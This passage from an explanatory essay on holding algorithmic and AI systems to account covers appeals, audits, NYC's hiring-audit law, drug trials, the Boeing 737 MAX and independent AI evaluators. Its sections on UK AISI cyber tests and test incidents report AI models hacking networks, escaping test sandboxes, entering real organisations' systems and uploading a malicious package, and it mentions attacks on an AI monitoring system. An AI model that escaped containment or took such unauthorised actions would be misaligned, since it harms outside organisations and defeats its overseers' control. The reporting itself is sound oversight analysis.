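Now suppose reviewers look only at refusals that people have appealed, and 40% of those refusals are wrong. The limit rises to 0.4 × 0.25 / 0.6, or about 17%, and the same reviewers do much more good than harm. People know facts about their own lives that aren't in the model's data, so their appeals help reviewers find mistakes. This is a reason to spend money on appeals rather than on staff who approve every output. But appeals only work for people who know they can appeal and have the energy to do it, so an office should also have staff decide some unappealed cases again.

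### Why financial regulators doubt the human in the loop

Alexander reported in May 2026 that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board put overall accountability ahead of having a person in the loop, and similar arithmetic supports them. If a bank's fraud system flags 10,000 payments a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the bank needs about 83 hours of review a day, and 30 seconds is rarely enough time to investigate a score rather than just agree with it. The reviewer may also be blamed for a system she did not choose and cannot change.

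A senior manager who is responsible for the whole system has a reason to measure its mistakes, limit what it does and switch it off if it fails. But her responsibility for average performance is little comfort to a customer whose account the bank has frozen, because he still needs somebody to look at his payments.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that they let governments use flawed algorithms while giving a false sense of security. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts a system, and to submit that evidence to public review. Oversight by the Allegheny staff might meet this requirement, but oversight by the radiologists probably would not, at least with the instructions they had.

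### Pamuk's case against individual explanations

Pamuk doubts that explaining decisions to individuals gives them much power. A counterfactual explanation can give the state more control over someone's life, as with the parents who could keep their child by moving house. When many people change their behaviour to suit the model, its predictions also look more accurate, which makes the model harder to reform. Such explanations also imply that the problem lies with the person rather than the system.

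Pamuk also uses the example of the US programme that searches foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorism. If the government told a student that she would have kept her visa had she not posted a particular political slogan, the explanation would help other students keep their visas. But it would also teach them to censor themselves, and nobody would learn whether the policy was justified.

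Publishing technical information has a different drawback. Most people cannot interpret a list of a model's parameters. Experts usually make a model understandable by building a simpler one that imitates it, and they decide which features to keep. Officials often cannot check the experts' work, and the experts may work for the company that sold the system. Citizens then depend on people they did not elect and cannot remove. In Allegheny County, officials published much of the data and methodology and invited outside evaluations. Researchers reached conflicting conclusions about whether the model was biased, and Pamuk complains that no public forum ever settled the question.

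Pamuk proposes that officials publicly justify the whole system, including its aims and its effects on different groups. For the visa programme, they would have to say how they defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used as examples, and how many innocent students they would accept losing for each real supporter they found. Pamuk also thinks existing law is too narrow a standard, because a model that redistributes benefits and burdens is more like a new policy than a routine application of an old one.

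Pamuk's best evidence is the algorithm the United Kingdom used to set A-level grades in 2020. Almost 40% of pupils received lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools suffered most. The algorithm broke no anti-discrimination law, and in Pamuk's view it met the usual procedural standards. But because the government had explained that it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep each school's results close to its past results, people could see how these choices had produced the unfair grades. They protested, the government dropped the algorithm within days, and two senior officials lost their jobs.

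The pupils had advantages that most people affected by government software lack. They got their results on the same day, could compare them with their classmates' and had parents who vote. People who lose disability support get their letters at different times, seldom know each other and may be too ill to protest. Pamuk admits that justifying a system publicly does not guarantee that anyone will respond, and Robodebt survived years of public criticism.

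Public justification also can't correct an error in one person's case. Pamuk's criticism is strongest against governments that offer individual explanations instead of defending the system. A claimant would reasonably want both a public justification of the system and a tribunal to hear her case, and she would probably choose the tribunal if she could have only one.

### Which safeguards need someone to understand the system

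| Safeguard | What it can do if nobody understands the system | When someone has to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell people that a decision exists and that software played a part | Never |
| Access to one's data | Reveal wrong or missing facts | To show that the system weighed correct facts badly |
| Reasons | State the rule, the facts and what would have changed the result | To confirm that the stated reasons produced the result |
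| Human reviewer who sees mainly the score | Very little | Nearly always |
| Hearing or appeal that decides the case afresh | Correct any kind of mistake, if there is other evidence | When the system's output is the only evidence |
| Hard look review | Check whether officials tested the system, considered alternatives and answered objections | To judge whether the tests were good enough |
| Public justification | Let voters dispute aims, priorities and results | To measure the results |

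Most of these safeguards can help even when nobody can explain the model. Their success usually depends mainly on whether the reviewer has evidence that does not come from the system. A tribunal can send a claimant to a doctor, and Allegheny's staff could compare a score with what a caller had said. Misra's jury mostly had evidence from Horizon, and a reviewer who sees only a welfare score has nothing to compare it with.

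Governments can secure some of this evidence in advance by keeping medical reports, payslips and original documents in a form that people can read, and by giving the claimant copies. They can also place the burden of proof on whoever controls the system, as the Dutch court in effect did. Then a claimant doesn't lose because of a score that nobody can check.

Predictions are the hardest to contest. A doctor can examine a woman who says she is too ill to work, but no examination could have shown whether Loomis would commit another crime. At most he could have shown that the model was often wrong about people like him, and that would have required testing it on many past defendants, which no individual defendant can afford.

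## Tests and audits: checking a system without understanding it

Eric Loomis could not afford to test a risk model on thousands of past defendants, but a government can. Its testers do not need to know how the model works. Similarly, people have long accepted medicines because tests showed they worked, without knowing how.

### Medicines nobody could explain

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. A regulator today could approve a drug even if no one knew how it worked, because approval depends mainly on trials.

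Suppose a company believes that a pill prevents heart attacks. It recruits 4,000 people at risk, and a computer randomly assigns half to the pill and half to an identical dummy. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. After a year, 35 people on the pill and 65 on the dummy have had heart attacks. If the pill did nothing, each of the 100 heart attacks would be equally likely in either group, like a coin toss, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 200 trials.

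The patients differ in diet, genes and perhaps things no scientist has thought of, but random assignment spreads these differences fairly evenly between the groups, so the researchers don't need a theory of heart disease. The US regulator approves AI-based medical devices in a similar way, and Rost notes that its approval rests on evidence any qualified person can review.

Trials still miss some harms. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004, five years after it went on sale, because a longer trial had shown more heart attacks and strokes among people who took it for over 18 months.

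### A proof that a computer checked

Mathematics offers a stricter kind of check. A large hospital's rota might have to meet a long list of conditions, such as "Anna works on Monday, or Ben works on Tuesday, or Carla has Wednesday off". Anyone can check a finished rota by going down the list, but finding one that meets every condition may be very hard, because 100 yes-or-no choices give 2¹⁰⁰ possible rotas, a number with 31 digits.

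Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. For about 25 years, many of them assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest cases with n choices grows at least as fast as 2 to the power c × n, for some fixed number c above zero. They called this the Exponential Time Hypothesis and used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had refuted the hypothesis. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), the model found a method whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). Because √log n keeps growing, though very slowly, the exponent eventually falls below c × n for any positive c, however small.

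The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The core that checks the steps has only a few thousand lines of code and is the same for every theorem, so many people have examined it. Someone who trusts that core can accept a proof without following the argument.

People still have to read the statement that Lean checked. If someone had entered the wrong definition of running time, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of a different statement. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and specialists can compare it with what they meant to prove.

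Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so human understanding came after the check. Specialists were already using the result. A 1 November post on *Computational Complexity*, Fortnow and Gasarch's blog on the theory of computing (2026), discussed the result's effect on other problems and assumed that the proofs were correct.

### What makes such a check possible

The pill, the rota and the proof have several things in common:

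- there is a precise standard, fixed in advance, for what counts as success
- the checker is simpler than the thing it checks
- failures show up
- the test resembles the real use

Without a precise standard, testers can argue over whether a system passed. If the checker is as complicated as the system, the checker needs checking too. When failures stay hidden, a bad system has the same record as a good one. A result from one setting also may not hold in another, as happened with the drug rofecoxib. A proof largely avoids this last problem because it covers every case, but it applies only to the mathematical method, not the computer that runs it.

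Risk-limiting audits of paper ballots meet all these conditions, which is why they can check a counting machine that nobody understands. The welfare office's scoring model is harder to check because doctors disagree about who is too ill to work and many wrong refusals never come to light. Some of its work would be easier to check, such as whether it copied the right dates from a medical letter.

### How much a clean record proves

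Suppose testers give the welfare office's software 10,000 medical letters and it copies every date correctly. It may still make mistakes. If it fails in a share p of cases, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance that it passes all n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A system that fails 3 times in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, and a system with a higher failure rate is even less likely to do so. If a system passes all 10,000, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. After n tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3.

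If the country's public services use the software 100 million times, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000. To bring this upper limit down to 300 failures, the testers would need a million tests without a mistake. To bring it down to one, they would need about 300 million, three times the number of real uses.

The limit also depends on how the testers chose the letters. If they took 100 real letters and reworded each one 100 times, they ran something closer to 100 tests than 10,000, and the limit is nearer 3%. If only 50 of the letters came from people with a rare illness, the limit for those people is about 6%, however well the software did on everyone else's.

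Testers can also miss failures. If they notice only one wrong date in five, a clean record is compatible with a failure rate five times as high, or 150,000 failures in 100 million uses.

The limit no longer applies if real use differs from the test. Suppose all 10,000 test letters were typed, but one real letter in ten is handwritten and the software misreads half of those. The software will then fail in 5% of cases, or 5 million times in 100 million. The limit also no longer applies once the supplier updates the software. It offers little protection against a hacker or fraudster who looks for inputs that make the system fail.

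### Auditing an organisation, a model or an application

The word "audit" covers examinations of quite different things.

An audit of an organisation examines how a company or ministry runs its AI, including who is responsible for the system, whether staff keep records and what happens after a complaint. An audit of a model tests the model apart from any particular use. An audit of an application examines a model in use, along with the data it receives, the staff who act on its output and the people it affects.

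A system can pass one kind of audit and fail another. A supplier's model might read medical letters almost perfectly in the laboratory but make mistakes on the blurred scans it receives from a welfare office. An audit of the model would miss this problem, but an audit of the application should catch it. An audit of the organisation might reveal that nobody at the office was responsible for comparing the model's output with the paper letters. When a minister announces that independent auditors have approved a system, it is worth asking whether they examined the model, the application or the organisation.

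### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the best-documented tests of an audit requirement. It was the first American law of its kind, according to the city Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Since July 2023, employers who use certain software to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

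The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) mainly requires auditors of hiring software to calculate impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity. If the software passes 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 45% divided by 60%, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, although it may face a lawsuit under older discrimination laws. The auditor does not have to check whether the software picks good workers, or whether it treats older or disabled applicants fairly.

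The city's rules also let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, so the published ratio may not describe that employer's own hiring. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list further problems with the required data and measures. They work for a company that sells software for these audits, so they had little reason to criticize the law.

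Researchers from Cornell University and other organisations looked at 391 employers during the law's first year and found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the law covers software only if an employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement. An employer who decides that its recruiters have the last word can conclude that it has nothing to publish, and outsiders cannot tell whether that conclusion is correct.

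The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked published audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about some auditors' independence.

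The department relied mostly on public complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Applicants also cannot complain about software they don't know about, and they are often unaware of it, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025).

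The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to investigate fully the problems that the Comptroller had found. It also declined to look for violations beyond complaints, which leaves it with little evidence of any that go unreported.

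In August 2026 the Comptroller followed up on a related subject, the city's own use of AI, and criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies that the consumer department has become more active under a new commissioner, with more money and staff. But the department enforces many other laws, so it could become much stricter without paying more attention to hiring software.

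### What the British network tests found

Tests of the most advanced AI models have better funding and more expert testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and asks a model to break into them. The standard is fairly clear, since the model either takes control of the network or does not.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in, and the government's cybersecurity agency reviewed the design.

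AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it completed, both without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. By the same arithmetic as before, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78% under these conditions, with 95% confidence.

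However, AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI puts between the model and ordinary users, so it tested the model and not the product that people can buy. No security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A real company with an alert security team would probably be harder to break into.

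A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 26%, and an attacker with a few thousand dollars could keep trying. OpenAI's internal rules call a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, it said it could not rule out this level, and it sensibly strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof. However, the company still has a good deal of discretion over how many systems count as "many".

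### Whether tests would foresee a jump

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". AI progress had already outpaced the institute's forecasts. AISI measures the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. The first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times over a year, and the second about 5.9 times. Newer models then exceeded the second estimate too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

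A pass-or-fail test gives little warning of a jump in ability, because a model that nearly passes gets the same result as one that fails badly. Tests with partial credit give more warning. On the easier network, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, so officials could see that models were getting closer to finishing.

Even detailed tests can disagree. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. Someone who looked only at the Elite results would have seen no progress, even though GPT-6 Astra always got into Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

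Testers measure existing models, and a forecast about the next one is a guess about whether a trend will continue. A government that waits for a model to pass the test before writing rules may therefore have very little time to act. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI released it within about a week.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 some of the tests themselves did damage. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that a review of its own tests had found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

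An outside partner built these tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

Anthropic's first search for the incidents covered about 141,000 records of test runs, but missed a set of others that also had internet access. In August, while preparing records for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident. Its model had broken into somebody's computers during a test in January, and the company had not known for seven months. It then searched about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment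 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases of similar or worse severity.

The incidents also show how much a failure rate depends on the test. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned"* (2026) reports that the first three happened in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, while in many of Anthropic's runs the model may have had no way to reach the internet. Neither figure measures how often such a model would misbehave in an ordinary office.

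AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other AI models simulated the whole computer environment, so the tested model could not affect any real system. GPT-6 Astra tried more unauthorised attacks than two earlier OpenAI models. Such simulations are much safer but less realistic, and recent models can often tell them from real use. Testers of dangerous abilities therefore have to give up some realism to keep other people safe, as drug researchers do when they leave pregnant women out of early trials.

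### Power's charge that audits become rituals

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, made the best-known case against relying on audits. Auditors often cannot judge the work, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. For example, a hospital inspector who cannot tell whether the surgery is good checks that the hospital has a procedure for reviewing surgery. This reassures the public but may tell them very little about the surgery.

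Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. An organisation might set up a department that produces documents for the auditors while everyone else works as before. Or staff might concentrate on whatever auditors can count and neglect the rest.

Under New York's hiring law, an employer could pay for an audit, publish a ratio and keep the same software, and the city would probably not notice if the audit was poor. If a company can automate most of the calculations, the employer may hardly have to think about fairness.

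Defenders of audits can reply that the published audits gave the Comptroller something to check. Without the law, nobody outside those 32 companies could have found the 17 problems. An audit is mostly a ritual if bad systems pass it about as often as good ones, and a regulator can measure this by planting faults. The regulator could alter a copy of the welfare model to ignore letters from psychiatrists, put it among the systems that auditors examine, and see whether they notice.

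Suppose 10% of systems have a serious fault, and auditors never raise a false alarm and catch real faults as often as planted ones. If they catch 90% of planted faults, only about 1% of the systems they approve are faulty. If they catch 20%, about 8% of approved systems are faulty, so approval is weak evidence that a system has no serious fault. Regulators can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, so this method can't show how well auditors catch other kinds.

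The Comptroller did something similar by repeating the department's work on the same 32 audits and comparing the results. The department probably wouldn't have ordered this review itself, but it neither chose the Comptroller nor paid for the work.

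## Trusted intermediaries: relying on those who do the checking

The New York State Comptroller's staff repeated the city's checks of its hiring audits and got a different answer, which is how New Yorkers can know that the city did the work badly. Few of them have read the 32 audits, so they rely on the Comptroller's findings, just as travellers rely on an aviation regulator to declare a plane safe. People who cannot check a system themselves have to rely on an intermediary that can, and they need some way to tell a good intermediary from a bad one.

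### Judging the judge

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment measured how long a type of subatomic particle lasts. It took so many skills and so much labour that no author could have done or even checked all of it, and each relied on the others. Hardwig concluded that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reason to think somebody else has it.

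A layperson who relies on an expert needs grounds for trusting that expert, and these are harder to find when experts disagree. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) suggests considering the experts' performance in debate, agreement among experts, conflicts of interest, track records, and the judgments of people who assess experts, including formal qualifications.

Goldman gives considerable weight to track records because some expert claims become easy to check later. Most people cannot calculate the date of the next solar eclipse, but they can see whether it happens when an astronomer said it would. Goldman is more cautious about relying on the number of people who agree. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than he does alone.

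The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness in *A Question of Trust* (2002), her lectures for the BBC. Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness depends on whether someone is competent, honest and reliable. Successful fraudsters win people's trust without being trustworthy. A government should therefore give people the means to trust good AI inspectors and distrust bad ones, rather than set out to raise public trust in its inspectors.

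### Goldman's tests on a real dispute

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models, with a section on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had read a longer private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

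A reader with no technical training can assess some of the arguments. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version stated that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated 1.97 for one of the indicators. A reader can see that the public wording left out something useful without knowing how Anthropic measures research. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and then an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. Those planned changes suggest that Anthropic probably accepted some of the criticism.

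Counting how many other experts agree helps much less. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and newsletters and news sites repeated this widely. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), for example, cites the estimate as a reason for new laws. But these writers had not seen the data, so their agreement, like that of a guru's followers, adds little evidence that the estimate is right.

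Qualifications are not much help either, because AI evaluators, unlike doctors and accountants, do not need a licence. The best substitute is the opinion of bodies that know the field. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that AISI helps to fund METR, and METR lists written testimony that its president gave to the US Senate in September.

Anthropic had an obvious financial interest, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and IT之家 reports an expected valuation of over $2 trillion. METR takes no money from Anthropic for this work and no donations from AI companies or their staff. However, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Such ties would tend to make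 METR too gentle, so its criticism of Anthropic is more convincing than its agreement. METR may also be biased in the other direction. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, presumably from donors who worry about AI, and an evaluator that never found anything worrying might raise less.

A clean track record is weak evidence that the risk of a catastrophe is low. Even if the chance were 1 in 100 a year, there would be about a 90% probability of going ten years without one. METR's narrower claims are easier to check. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and by late 2027 people should be able to see whether that was right.

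These tests mildly favour METR on the early-warning threshold. The two sides agree about the risk itself, and the reader can do little more than note this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so even a well-qualified outsider could not check the reasoning.

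### How Boeing came to certify its own plane

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the plane was already climbing steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS would wait five seconds and do it again.

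The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not employ enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. For decades it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose these employees, paid them, and had them report to Boeing managers. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of these employees.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a US House committee report, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic", but Boeing went on assuming that pilots would respond in four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

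At first, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the safety assessment it had sent to the FAA still contained the old figure. That year a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials responsible for pilot training agreed without knowing about the higher limit. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

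The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and regulators abroad largely relied on its judgement. In October 2018 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way, killing 157. China grounded the MAX the next day, European regulators the day after that, and the FAA on 13 March.

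MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, was understandable. An engineer could have explained in a minute why relying on a single sensor was dangerous, and the FAA had engineers who would have understood. The agency approved the plane because the people who were supposed to inform it worked for Boeing.

### What the failure shows about good checkers

Boeing appointed and paid the employees who checked its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a 2016 survey that a House committee obtained, 39% of these employees reported feeling undue pressure. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA the power to approve each appointment.

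There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are appointed and paid affects the honesty of their reports. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that only 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements found that 59% did. For about half of the 473 factories in the study, the regulator then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their emissions. The reform changed several things at once, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

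Boeing's case also shows that a checker needs more than a legal right to information. The FAA could have asked for the simulator results, but it didn't know they existed. No one outside the FAA did its job either. Boeing's representatives had no right to publish what they knew, and most airline pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash. Foreign regulators could have checked the plane themselves, but before the crashes they mostly trusted the FAA. Afterwards the European regulator did its own review and let the plane fly again two months after the FAA did.

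Liability came only in January 2021, when Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted the only person prosecutors tried. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful only if its managers expect to pay, and Boeing's managers apparently worried more about the cost of simulator training than about liability.

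### Who checks advanced AI in late 2026

The table compares the main arrangements for checking the most powerful AI models.

| Checker | Who pays | Who appoints | Access | Right to publish | Legal consequences for the company | Rival checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff inside Anthropic | METR's donors and some governments | Anthropic chose METR | Laptops, offices and many internal tools, but not everything | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR may criticise | None | Other evaluators, including Accenture |
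| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI supplies computing | OpenAI chose them and approves Transluce's staff | Set separately for each project | Yes, with redactions | None | Four assessors, mostly on different questions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The government | What companies agree to | Publishes many results | None | American centre, non-profits |
| American testing centre | Taxpayers, about $10 million a year | The Commerce Department | What companies agree to | Tests are secret | None | UK institute, non-profits |
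| European Commission | EU budget | Itself; it may bring in outside experts | Can demand documents, model access and source code | Must protect trade secrets | Fines, or limits on selling the model | EU courts and a panel of scientists |
| Licensed private verifiers (proposals) | Not settled | Government licenses or assigns them | Set by law | Depends on the law | Could include liability for harm | Other licensed firms |

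METR has the best access of any outsider. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it financially. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove details in certain categories, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may then say whether it thinks each removal was justified. Anthropic compares METR's staff with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair about METR's access but misleading about its power because, as Gyges objects, a bank cannot send its examiners away, while Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

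Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment suggests the company is right.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks, and OpenAI decides on any request for more time. Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can take disputes to the safety committee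 of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project involving six people for four months.

These terms probably matter most for conversations with staff, given what happened at Boeing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the researchers establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complaining that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to employees it has not approved in advance, and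 that it expects these relationships to deepen.

Mowshowitz thinks that Altman has not kept his promise, but that OpenAI deserves credit for inviting credible critics when nobody forced it to. Both points seem right. Evaluators can find real problems even with limited access. In October METR reported that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. Access also creates risks, since an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is a tempting target. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes no sensitive information leaked.

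Government testers answer to voters, but they depend on the companies' cooperation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when AISI examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it could not verify whether the final version of the safeguards worked. OpenAI had no duty to wait for that verification. The American centre is weaker still. Kornbluh, who campaigns for stricter rules, contrasts its budget of about $10 million with the $2.1 billion that the US drug regulator spends overseeing medicines. Rost notes that the drug regulator also publishes summaries of its decisions and holds its advisory meetings in public, so outsiders can dispute its decisions, which they cannot do when tests are secret.

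The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from the companies that supply these models and, if that is not enough, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine companies, including those that refuse access, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

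These powers are new, and the Commission will need staff who can use them. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company can argue that the Commission has no authority over models used only inside the company. Transluce may not publish anything about such models either. The strongest models may therefore get the least public scrutiny when mistakes are most likely.

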